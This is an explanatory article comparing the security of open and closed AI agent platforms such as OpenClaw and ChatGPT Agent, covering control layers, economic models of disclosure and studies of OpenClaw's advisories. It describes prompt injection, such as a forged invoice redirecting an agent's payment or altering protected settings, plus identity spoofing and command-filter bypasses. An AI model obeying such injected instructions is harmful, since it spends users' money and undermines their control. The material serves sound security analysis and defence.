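# Open and closed AI agent platforms: security flaws, patches and guardrails compared

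## What makes an agent platform open or closed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. An agent platform is the software that connects them and lets the model run commands, browse the web, send messages and use stored passwords. The makers of open platforms such as OpenClaw, n8n and Flowise publish the code, and whoever installs the software runs it. Companies control closed products such as ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and 23 of them were fully closed.

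An agent platform can be open in some layers and closed in others, because a different party can control each layer. A security flaw can be in any layer, and who can fix it depends on which one.

### One invoice through seven layers

Suppose someone asks an agent to watch a mailbox and pay the electrician's invoice when it arrives.

The model is the trained network that takes in the text of the email and produces the next step, such as a request to pay 240 euros to a given account. If the model is open-weight, the user has downloaded its parameters, and the developer cannot withdraw or alter that copy. Otherwise it runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor decides which version runs, what it refuses and who may use it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

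A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that turns text into action. It combines the user's request and the email into a prompt, finds the payment request in the model's reply, checks whether the user allows it, and carries it out. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide this program, which they call the runtime, into a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a skill loader, a memory writer, a network client and a permission gate. They describe ordinary faults, such as a permission check that runs after the action it should have stopped. These faults are serious because each component runs with the same rights on the machine as the whole agent, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any one of them.

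Tools are single functions the harness offers to the model, in this example "read the mailbox" and "make a payment". Skills are add-ons that teach the agent a longer procedure. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes them as small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files. A stranger may well have written the skill that extracts the amount from the invoice. An OpenClaw user can install skills from ClawHub, the project's registry, or from elsewhere, while the vendor of a closed product decides what its users can add.

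Stored credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent act as the user, for example at a bank or in a mailbox. In OpenClaw, a component called the Gateway stores them, along with the chat connections and the rules on what the agent may do, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. In a hosted product, the vendor's servers hold the connections to the user's accounts.

The host machine is the computer that runs the agent's commands. By default, OpenClaw runs them on the same machine as the Gateway, without a sandbox and without asking first. The operator can instead send them to a sandbox, a second paired machine or a throwaway cloud machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is hosted when it runs inside ChatGPT. There it works in an isolated container and delivers a proposed code change for review, an OpenAI speaker explained at a 2025 AI Engineer conference.

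The update channel is how a new version reaches that machine. According to OpenClaw's *Updating*, users control this channel: they run a command to update, the automatic updater is off by default, and they can stay on a pinned version. A vendor that hosts its product replaces the program on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install.

The last element is the user's account with a vendor, which is governed by the vendor's terms of use. If the vendor suspends the account, the agent stops. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model has no such account, though their bank and email provider can still lock them out.

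The table shows who controls each layer in four common setups. Gemini CLI, in the third setup, is Google's command-line agent. The table lists both it and Codex as programs that run on the user's own computer.

| Layer | OpenClaw with a downloaded model | OpenClaw calling a vendor's model | OpenAI Codex or Gemini CLI | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
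| Harness | Public code; user can change it | Public code; user can change it | Public code; vendor leads development, user can change a copy | Vendor |
| Tools and skills | User | User | User, or the user's employer | Vendor sets the range; user picks within it |
| Stored credentials | User's machine | User's machine | User's machine | Vendor's servers |
| Host machine | User | User | User | Vendor |
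| Update channel | Project publishes; user installs | Same for the harness; vendor changes the model | Vendor publishes a harness that runs on the user's machine; vendor changes the model | Vendor |
| User account | None with a model vendor | With the model vendor | With the vendor | With the vendor |

The labels "open" and "closed" usually refer to a platform's harness. An open platform has public harness code that anyone may modify and run. On a closed platform, the vendor controls the code, the updates and the terms of use. A mixed platform has a public harness but either depends on a vendor for something else, most often the model, or is offered as a vendor's hosted service.

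OpenClaw is an open platform whichever model it calls, because its user can swap the model. Rudolph (2026) explains in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that setup for a new installation starts from whatever is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models. But an installation that depends on Claude or GPT is a mixed system in practice. The model's provider can cut off access, so in that respect the installation is closer to Codex than to OpenClaw with a downloaded model.

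Even the harness can be part open and part closed. The OpenClaw documentation describes plugins that let Codex, GitHub Copilot or an installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code drive the model, while OpenClaw still handles the chat channels, sessions and policy. With the Claude Code plugin, OpenClaw, which anyone may modify, runs a program that Anthropic controls.

A user who takes over a layer from a vendor also takes on the work the vendor did on it. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that downloaded models lack the safety filters of hosted providers, and it leaves the user to set tool permissions and defences accordingly.

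### OpenClaw

The Austria-based developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project, with a first recorded change on 25 November 2025. He first called it WhatsApp Relay, then Clawd, a pun on Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name, he and the project's community chose Moltbot, and the project became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. In the OpenClaw launch post, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site) and 2 million visitors in a single week. Two weeks later, the project had 196,000 stars, 10,000 recorded code changes and 600 contributors, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

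In a post on the blog steipete on 15 February, Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI to build an agent that "even my mum can use". Steinberger wrote that this would take access to the newest models and more thought about safety, and that OpenClaw would go to a foundation and stay open source.

That foundation now exists as an American non-profit. Its announcement on the OpenClaw site names OpenAI among the major donors and says that Steinberger, who leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, still makes the technical decisions. The lead developer of the best-known open platform therefore works for a company that sells a closed one. The foundation presents itself as neutral ground for every lab, and its list of more than thirty partner organisations, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent, lends some support to that claim. The MIT licence is probably a firmer protection, because it lets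 anyone copy the code, change it and carry on without the foundation. When the news broke, Kilo, a company that sells hosted OpenClaw, argued in *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* that "open" was "a promise, not a guarantee" until the foundation had its own governance and money.

The pace of development has been unusual. Rudolph, the foundation's community manager, counts 106 releases in 230 days, followed by a pause of nearly seven weeks that ended with version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. That release had 933 contributors and contained about half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted.

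### Three differences that people run together

OpenClaw, as it stood in January 2026, differed from ChatGPT Agent in at least three ways: whether the code was public, who operated the software, and whether a paid team maintained it. If one of them turned out to be safer, nobody could tell from this comparison alone which difference was responsible.

Whether a platform's code is public doesn't determine who runs it or who develops it. Kilo's hosted service, KiloClaw, runs public code, but the company operates it. Claude Code is closed, but people install it on their own machines. Codex's code is public, and OpenAI pays engineers to work on it.

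Companies other than large labs also fund agents with public code. According to press reports cited in the OpenClaw documentation, Nous Research, which makes a rival open agent named Hermes, raised $75 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. It plans to earn the money back through paid subscriptions. The OpenClaw maintainers contrast this with their own reliance on donations and invite readers to choose the incentive they prefer. They are describing a competitor, and their own largest donors include companies with products to sell, but they are right that projects with equally public code can be accountable to very different people.

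OpenClaw's history also separates funding from openness, because its funding changed while its code stayed public. In January, Steinberger was still working out how to pay maintainers properly. By the middle of the year, the foundation had hired a full-time team, and Tencent and Red Hat had assigned staff to the project. If the project's handling of flaws improved between those dates, openness cannot be the cause, though the surge in outside attention might be as good an explanation as the salaries.

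An organization can centrally control an agent even when its code is public. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's security staff manage an agent with a public harness by setting its configuration centrally, restricting which networks it can reach and logging what it does. OpenAI has also described running persistent agents like OpenClaw in-house, inside Codex's sandbox. Microsoft Scout, a product for companies, puts Microsoft's security controls around OpenClaw's code. An employer can therefore add much of what a closed platform offers to an open one, but someone has to do that work, and a person who installs OpenClaw at home mostly gets the defaults.

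### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions. This is possible because a language model takes in everything as one sequence of text. The harness can mark which part is the user's request and which part is an email, but the marks are also text, and training a model to observe them does not guarantee that it will. If a forged invoice contains an instruction to send the payment to a different account, the model may follow it.

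*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (March 2026) traces the exposure to the combination of untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensibility and privileged access in a single loop. The invoice agent has all four: anyone can send it email, it pays without asking, it may use a stranger's skill, and it has access to a bank account. Removing one reduces the danger but makes the agent less useful. An agent that only drafts payments for a person to approve is much harder to use for theft, but it saves that person less time.

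None of this depends on who can read the harness code. Given the same mailbox, ChatGPT Agent would read the same forged invoice. An OpenClaw installation that calls GPT or Claude even uses the same model family as most closed products. The protections around the model differ, however. Hosting the agent in an isolated container limits some harms by keeping a misled agent away from the files on the user's laptop. It does much less to stop the agent from paying the invoice, because the payment goes out through access that the user granted on purpose.

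Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry in his launch post. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* accounts for this by advising operators to restrict who can message the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. In the maintainers' experience, most failures are simple: "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

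### Security advisories and CVEs

Developers who fix a flaw in a program can publish a security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. One OpenClaw advisory, reproduced in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, concerns a list of protected settings that the model was not allowed to change. Developers updated the list by hand but did not keep up with new settings, so the model could still change some sensitive ones. A model manipulated by prompt injection could have altered how the agent runs commands or where it forwards credentials, and the change would have survived a restart. The advisory also gives the package name and the range of affected versions, which users need in order to act.

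A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its number gives the flaw a common name, and security scanners use the catalogue to find affected systems. A company with four thousand computers may learn only from such a scan that eleven of them run an old version of OpenClaw. Customers of a hosted product have no copy to scan. They can learn from an advisory that they were exposed, but they have no patch to install.

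Projects also differ in what they treat as a flaw. The OpenClaw maintainers close a report of prompt injection without action unless the injection also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. The protected-settings case qualified because a guard existed and failed. If an agent were misled into paying a forged invoice with permissions its owner had given it, the case would not qualify or appear in the record, even though the owner had lost money. An advisory can also exist without a CVE, and vice versa. On 27 August 2026 the Hermes repository listed no advisories and OpenClaw's listed 647, but outside organisations had published CVEs for Hermes.

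## Does publishing code help attackers or defenders more? The economic models

Publishing a project's code makes its flaws easier to find for everyone, including attackers. Supporters of open source stress the extra defenders, and critics stress the help to attackers. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, showed that the two effects cancel out under ideal conditions. He first made the argument in 2002 in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and later restated it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He argued that anyone who thinks one is safer should be able to name which ideal condition does not hold, and he never claimed that real open and closed programs are equally secure.

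### The equivalence argument

Some flaws show up after ten minutes of random testing and others only after a million hours. If a flaw has a small chance r of showing up in any given hour, and developers remove it the first time it appears, the chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−rt). It therefore adds r × e^(−rt) to the program's failure rate. This amount is close to zero for common flaws, which testing has almost certainly caught, and for very rare flaws, which hardly ever show up. Most of the danger left after t hours comes from flaws that appear about once in t hours.

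The program's failure rate is the sum of the failure rates of all its flaws. Suppose about as many flaws appear once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on. After t hours of testing, the sum then comes to K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Anderson argues from statistical physics that large programs should stay near this pattern over most of the range that matters. Reliability then grows only in proportion to testing time. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about once every 10,000 hours, and making it ten times more reliable takes ten times the testing.

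Suppose keeping the code secret makes every flaw L times harder to find. Anderson calls this factor λ and cites an estimate of three to five for mature systems. If the testers had the source code but the attackers don't, the attackers' success rate drops to K/(Lt). With L at 5, they find one flaw every 50,000 hours.

But if the testers also worked without the source, their 10,000 hours removed only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with it would have. Someone who could read the code would then find a flaw every 2,000 hours. An attacker who can't read it takes five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as for the open program. The closed program contains more flaws, but each one is harder to find, so L cancels and the rate is again K/t.

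The same calculation shows why a leak is a problem for a vendor that relied on secrecy. If nobody with access to the source had ever tested the program, attackers who obtained the code would find flaws five times as fast as if it had been open from the start. Claude Code's source did leak, but Anthropic's engineers had always been able to read it.

### Where the symmetry breaks

The cancellation depends on several assumptions, some of which Anderson lists and some of which are implicit in the algebra:

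- The program has enough flaws for averages to mean something.
- The flaws are independent, so finding one does not help anyone find another.
- Testers and attackers search at random.
- Developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it, and their fixes add no new ones.
- Secrecy slows testers and attackers by the same factor.
- The open and closed programs start with code of the same quality and get the same amount of testing.

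The assumption of equal slowing looks the weakest, because a vendor pays staff who can read the source. Anderson answered that dozens of paid testers might work on a product for months, but tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the source, and their effort soon outweighs the testers' even if L is 100. That works for crashes, which users run into by accident, but less well for security flaws. Rescorla pointed out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that people rarely trigger these in normal use, so somebody usually has to look for them.

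Anderson's algebra can also cover testing by staff and outsiders together. Suppose the vendor's staff test for A hours with the source, and outsiders test for B hours without it. Attackers on the closed program then succeed at a rate of K/(LA + B). If the vendor instead publishes the code and outsiders test for C hours, the rate is K/(A + C). Secrecy therefore gives attackers a lower success rate when (L − 1) × A is larger than C − B. With L at 5, publishing the code lowers the rate only if it attracts more than four extra hours of outside testing for every hour of staff testing.

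The answer therefore depends on the project. In January 2026 OpenClaw had almost no paid maintainers and a huge amount of outside attention, so it had little to gain from secrecy. A company with a large security team and few outside volunteers has more to gain from it. Outside work improves security only if the people who find flaws report them and somebody fixes them.

Some parts of a program also get more testing than others. Volunteers tend to work on whatever annoys them, and Anderson doubted that the Linux community would ever examine its smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. But he also thought testers paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than competitors or ambitious students. Experienced testers go straight to recently added code, and a public repository shows attackers exactly which code that is. OpenClaw's rapid releases are a problem because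 new code has had almost no testing, however long the rest of the program has been in use.

The assumption that flaws are fixed immediately almost never holds. Anderson cites a study that found IBM repaired flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, and customers often have good reason to delay an update that might break something. The delay is worse for an open project because the fix itself is public. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that language models have made it easy to work back from a published fix to the flaw it repairs. In two cases that July, involving WordPress and the Java library Fastjson, outsiders built working attacks before the researchers who found the flaws had released the details. A vendor that hosts its product and keeps the code private can update every customer's copy before anyone outside sees the change.

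Prompt injection has no installable fix yet, so more testing doesn't lower the failure rate in the way the model requires. The equivalence argument therefore applies only to ordinary faults in the harness.

### One attacker against a large vendor

Attackers have a numerical advantage even when both sides have equal access to the code. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with a program that contains a million flaws, each of which appears once in a billion hours. Anyone who tests the program will find a flaw about every thousand hours. An attacker who works on it part-time, for 1,000 hours a year, finds one flaw. The defender has the source code, dozens of specialists and help from allied governments, which together allow ten million hours of testing a year.

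Anderson wrote that the defender finds 100,000 flaws in that year and so has a 10% chance of knowing about the attacker's. Both figures are ten times too high. At one flaw per thousand hours, ten million hours yield about 10,000 flaws, or 1% of the total. The correction strengthens his point, because a defender who puts in ten thousand times the attacker's effort will still have missed the attacker's flaw 99 times out of 100. After ten years the attacker has ten flaws, and the defender still has only about a 10% chance of knowing any particular one of them.

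Secrecy would help a little. If it slowed the attacker fivefold, finding the first flaw would take five years of evenings instead of one, or one year for a group of five. Anderson thought changing the program was more promising. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of flaws. Or designers could make the part that security depends on small enough to check completely. Most local agents are far from meeting that condition because their harnesses have no internal barriers.

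Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010), in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, modeled the contest as a race and concluded that secrecy does help. Every attacker and every defender gets one chance per day to find a given flaw, and whoever finds it first wins, with ties going to the attackers. If p is the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw on a given day, the defenders' chance of winning cannot exceed 1 − p. Adding defenders brings that chance closer to the limit, but only slowing the attackers down raises the limit itself.

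The researchers tried the model on an imaginary project with a million lines of code, 15 flaws and 500 attackers. In one version, each defender has a 0.001% chance per day of finding a particular flaw. A closed project whose attackers are ten times slower needs 7,360 defenders to have a 90% chance of finding all 15 flaws first. An open project needs 124,176, so opening the code would have to attract about seventeen times as many defenders. When the researchers raised the daily chance to 0.005% for both attackers and defenders, no number of defenders was enough for the open project.

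These numbers are only as reliable as their inputs, and Härtig and colleagues acknowledge that they found no conclusive research on how many attackers there are. More importantly, they assume that all defenders can read the source, whether the project is open or closed, and they leave out people who test a closed product from outside. In Anderson's terms, they apply L only to attackers, so it can't cancel, and the two models therefore differ mainly in who they assume does the testing.

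### Who pays for the testing

Both models take the hours of testing as given, but someone has to do that work or pay for it. *The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, reviews why markets tend to supply too little testing.

Buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson and Moore borrow the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart won't pay $2,000, so the owners of good cars don't sell, and the price ends up near $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security has similar trouble recovering the money. Customers reward new features and early release, which makes it rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", especially when a company is trying to establish a platform before its rivals do.

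Published code should help with this, since a buyer can have someone inspect it. Few buyers do, and counting known flaws instead is misleading. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, became public in 2014. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), by the end of 2016 the project had tripled its monthly code changes, found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and made its code much less complex. A buyer comparing flaw counts would have thought OpenSSL was safer before Heartbleed, when it was neglected.

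Another reason is that the person who could prevent the harm often doesn't suffer it. American banks had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could usually blame the customer. British banks spent more on security but had more fraud, because their staff had little reason to take complaints seriously. Anderson and Moore add that software vendors have passed most of the risk on to customers. Volunteers are no better able to bear it, and OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability. If an agent pays a forged invoice because a permission check failed, the loss falls first on the user, who probably didn't help write the code for that check.

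Open projects also have a free-rider problem. A company that uses a free program benefits from every flaw others find in it, whether or not it helps look for them. The economist Hal Varian modelled what happens when each party chooses its own effort. If security depends on the total effort, whoever gains most relative to their costs does the work and everyone else contributes nothing. Total effort still rises as more people join, but it stays below the best level for the group. If security depends on the weakest effort, adding people makes security worse.

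Software involves both situations. Testing is closer to a sum of efforts, but one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, so Anderson and Moore conclude that companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers. An open project that takes code from hundreds of people for one release, as OpenClaw did, needs somebody to review it all. Large users can leave that work to others until something goes wrong, and OpenSSL suggests that it may take a crisis to change their minds. A closed vendor doesn't depend on volunteers, but it has to divide its budget between testing and features that customers can see.

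### When secrecy protects and when it doesn't

Anderson asked how much openness helps each side on average. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), law professor Peter Swire asked when it should help one side much more than the other. Security experts say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire started from the observation that these slogans can't both be right everywhere, and sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

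| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The case for open source depends on three claims: disclosure tells attackers little they couldn't learn anyway, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others who need them. Swire thought advocates often took all three for granted.

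Secrecy works best against a first attack, which is how he explains the difference between computers and military bases. A hidden trap may stop the first patrol, but it is much less useful against someone who can try ten thousand times without risk and learn from each failure. Attackers can do this with mass-market software. A closed agent that people install on their own computers, such as Claude Code, gives an attacker a private copy to experiment on. With a hosted agent such as ChatGPT Agent, the vendor may notice the attempts and suspend the account, so the agent's secrets should last longer.

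Swire also concluded that disclosure helps most when a program has many independent users, when there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. OpenClaw's users fit this description well. The project can't privately warn everyone who runs a copy, so its warnings also reach attackers. A vendor that hosts an agent can fix it first and then decide what to publish.

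### Does finding flaws use them up?

The case for looking for flaws assumes that each one found and fixed leaves fewer for attackers. Eric Rescorla wasn't convinced. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it, along with a fix, will lead to some attacks on people who don't update. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, in which case there will be a period of secret attacks followed by the public ones. If p is the chance of that rediscovery, publication reduces the total harm only when

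p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage.

If the secret attacks would do a fifth as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 83%. p can only be that high if the supply of flaws is small enough to run down, in which case people should find fewer flaws as a program ages.

To check, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from an American government index and worked out how old each was when it became public. He also examined two closed systems, Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106), and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51). Regressions showed no statistically significant decline in discoveries for any of the four. Even when he left in a sampling bias that exaggerates the decline, half of the flaws took around two and a half years to be discovered.

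The closed systems had been on sale for about four years longer, so the totals don't show that the open ones were safer. A flat rate of discovery doesn't prove that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible either, because more people may have been looking as the programs became popular, and Rescorla couldn't measure their effort. One real difference he found between open and closed code is that a closed vendor can sometimes fix a flaw without revealing it, by including the fix in a routine update, while an open project generally can't. He wasn't sure how well this worked, because there were persistent rumours that attackers reverse-engineered the updates.

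Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They chose OpenBSD, an open operating system whose developers had long put security first, and traced 140 vulnerabilities through 15 versions and seven and a half years to find when each entered the code. Of these, 87 had been there from the start. Developers fixed 55 of them in the first seven half-year periods and 32 in the next eight, and statistical tests confirmed that the rate was falling. The decline was slow, as the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years. The old code also remained important, since at least 61% of the lines in the latest version had not changed since the first.

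This is good evidence that a careful project can reduce the number of flaws left in its code. It is weak evidence about open code in general, because OpenBSD is unusually careful and the study didn't compare it with a closed project. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, so people may have lost interest in the old code.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, and found that both programs had become more secure, although newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code. Some of that gap may reflect how many people attack and study browsers, but both programs are open, so a gap that size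 between an open agent and a closed one could also have nothing to do with openness.

Two other studies bear on Rescorla's calculation. Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, challenged the idea that rediscovery is rare, and Anderson and Moore report that he found it to be likely. They also describe work by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that after a flaw was published, vendors released fixes faster and attacks increased, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time. Publication therefore did harm, as Rescorla said, but it also improved vendors' behaviour, which his calculation left out. However, Arora's result concerns the publication of flaws, and a closed vendor can face that pressure without publishing its code.

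### What cheap AI search changes

Most of these studies date from a time when a skilled person had to read the code. AI models now do much of that reading, and the amount of searching for flaws has risen sharply. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,492 GitHub-reviewed security advisories for 2026 by 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw accounted for 629 of the 2026 advisories, more than any other project. The count shows that defenders are finding and publishing far more flaws in open code, but it doesn't include flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

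AI also undermines the assumption that people find different flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) describes a dozen people reporting the same problem to a project at about the same time, because they all ran the same tools. In Anderson's example, the defender had a 1% chance of knowing the attacker's flaw. If both sides use the same model on the same code, that chance should be much higher, and the outcome depends on who runs it first. Rescorla's p also goes up, which strengthens the case for fixing and publishing a flaw quickly.

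The free-rider problem gets worse in one respect. The reports are free, but volunteers have to sort the new ones from the duplicates. Outsiders may spend many hours searching a project's code for flaws when nobody on the project has time to act on what they find. Aniszczyk and colleagues also warn of a divide between developers who can afford the AI tools and those who can't.

AI's effect on L is less clear. L rises, making secrecy more valuable, if models benefit greatly from having the source, and falls if they work well without it. This question was behind an argument about Cal.com, which makes an appointment-scheduling tool and had been one of the best-known advocates of open source.

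On 14 April 2026 Cal.com announced that it would make its main code private. The project had nearly 1,000 contributors and more than 40,000 GitHub stars. According to Corbridge's *Update #47*, the company's reasons were that AI had made it very cheap to scan open code for vulnerabilities and that openness was no longer worth the risk to customers' data. Cal.com kept a slimmed-down version, Cal.diy, under an open licence.

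Max Corbridge set out the case for keeping source code closed when his security company was deciding whether to publish the code of its first product. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had just found thousands of vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including OpenBSD and Firefox, that experts had been examining for decades. A model can trace data through hundreds of files at once and connect small oddities that no human reader would keep in mind together. If a service is closed, the model can examine only its web pages, public interfaces and occasional revealing error messages, and has to guess the rest.

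L is the ratio between what a model finds with the source and what it finds without it, and Mythos's results measure only the first. The reply to Cal.com is that AI can probe closed products too, and Corbridge accepts that outsiders can still usefully test them. Automated methods for this predate language models. In 2010 Härtig and colleagues already cited tools that found flaws by feeding a program masses of odd inputs, and software that built an attack by comparing a program before and after a patch. A model that can read compiled code and keep trying should make such work easier still.

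That reply is strongest for closed software that people install, because the attacker has the whole program in a less readable form. It is weaker for a service like Cal.com's, where the program stays on the company's servers. L will probably be well above 1 there once the private code has changed a good deal from the version Cal.com published before April, since anyone may have kept a copy of that version.

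Cal.com also gave up many of its outside readers. Under the earlier formula, closing the code helps only if the company's own testing, multiplied by L − 1, exceeds the outside testing it lost. AI makes this easier, because a company can run the same models on its private code and needs fewer volunteers. But it could also run them on code that it keeps public, and fix what they find before each release. Corbridge considers this option, along with a split like Cal.com's, and says he is still undecided. A project that can't afford the tools would lose its volunteers by closing its code and have nothing to replace them.

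A company may have reasons besides security for keeping its code private. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which builds on Swire's model, treats competitive advantage as a separate reason for secrecy. Corbridge says that Cal.com's justification was neither a licensing dispute nor investor pressure. But private code is also harder for rivals to copy, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that mattered to Cal.com.

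Anderson wanted to see studies of a program that had split into an open and a closed version, since both would start from the same code. The open Cal.diy and the closed Cal.com are now such a pair. The comparison is imperfect because Cal.diy has fewer features and Cal.com holds the customer data that attackers would want.

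## Who finds the flaws in agent software

OpenClaw has the largest public record of flaws of any agent platform, so it is the best place to see who searches an open agent's code and what they find. The project had published 73 security advisories by mid-February 2026, 470 by 15 April and 602 by 15 May. Closed platforms have much smaller public records of flaws. But after Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code on 31 March, outsiders reported flaws in it within days.

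### What people found in OpenClaw

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted the first 470 advisories by the part of the program where each flaw occurred. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix. Just over half of the flaws were in the Gateway, which connects the other parts, or in the adapters that bring in messages from services such as Telegram and Slack.

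| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 |
| Message channels | 119 |
| Checking of commands before they run | 77 |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 11 |
| Everything else | 6 |

An OpenClaw user can list the people whose messages the agent should obey. In at least 13 of the channel advisories, the adapter compared the sender's display name or username with that list. People can change those names, so a stranger who took a listed name could give the agent orders. Messaging services also assign permanent IDs, and developers fixed the flaw mostly by deleting the code that accepted names. The mistake recurred because developers had written 15 adapters separately, with no shared way to check identity. The project had an automated test to check that usernames worked for Telegram,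 and the adapter passed it.

The command checker relied on another bad assumption, that a command's text was enough to tell whether it was on the approved list. People can write the same command in many ways, and researchers kept finding versions that got through.

Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, partly because the maintainers don't count prompt injection alone as a flaw.

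Zhang and colleagues grouped the flaws by type of mistake rather than by location. They recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of the 602 advisories published by 15 May and turned it into a benchmark called OpenClawBench. The most common mistakes were failures to check whether someone had permission for an action (77 advisories), failures to keep file access inside a permitted folder (31), and command injection (30), in which outside text ends up running as a command. Programmers have made these mistakes for decades, but they can do more harm in OpenClaw. A faulty permission check in an online shop might expose an order history, while one in OpenClaw can let a stranger run commands.

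Both studies depend on what people chose to report and what the project chose to publish. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) instead used 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues that described security problems with OpenClaw. They also found access control among the main weaknesses, along with exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. They didn't check whether attackers could exploit each problem, so their study supports the earlier findings about the kinds of flaw but not about how many there are.

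Standard scanning tools would have missed most of these flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tools on the code behind 217 advisories they had set aside for testing. Semgrep Pro flagged the right file for 22% of them, and CodeQL did so for 14%. When the researchers added ClawAudit, their set of rules written for agents, the figures rose to 67% and 75%. This measure is generous, because any warning in a file that developers later repaired counted as a success.

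The new rules also raised many false alarms. When the researchers ran them on all of OpenClaw as it stood in June, each tool produced more than 3,400 warnings, and only 6 of the 50 they checked by hand were right. Some mistakes are hard to spot because the code around them looks normal. If a list of forbidden items lacks an entry, for example, only someone who knows what the list should contain will notice.

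### What an advisory count measures

AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, supplied 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 advisories. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company's system found them in a couple of weeks and that ten were high or critical in severity. The next most productive reporter supplied nine. The credits that Fort compiled name many people who seem to have worked separately, although Suwansathit and colleagues call the 73 advisories a coordinated audit. Without AISLE's work, OpenClaw would probably have had fewer advisories that February for the same code.

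Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* gives a starker example from 1,352 Python package advisories that GitHub reviewed in the first half of 2026. The agent framework PraisonAI had 120 of them, including 38 from 18 June alone. LangChain and its related packages, which developers use to build agents, had six. OpenClaw isn't in this data because it isn't a Python package.

PraisonAI's code can't have become that much worse in a day. Many of its advisories trace a flaw through the code in the same step-by-step style, so Costa infers that somebody audited the project systematically, though the records don't show whether AI did the work. The maintainers have released fixes for all 120. LangChain's low number could mean that its code is better, or that nobody audited it in the same way during those six months.

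A project's popularity is a poor guide to how closely people have examined it. PraisonAI had 8,400 GitHub stars, while OpenClaw had about 388,000 by late August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. PraisonAI still had almost a fifth as many advisories as OpenClaw, a number that one determined team can produce.

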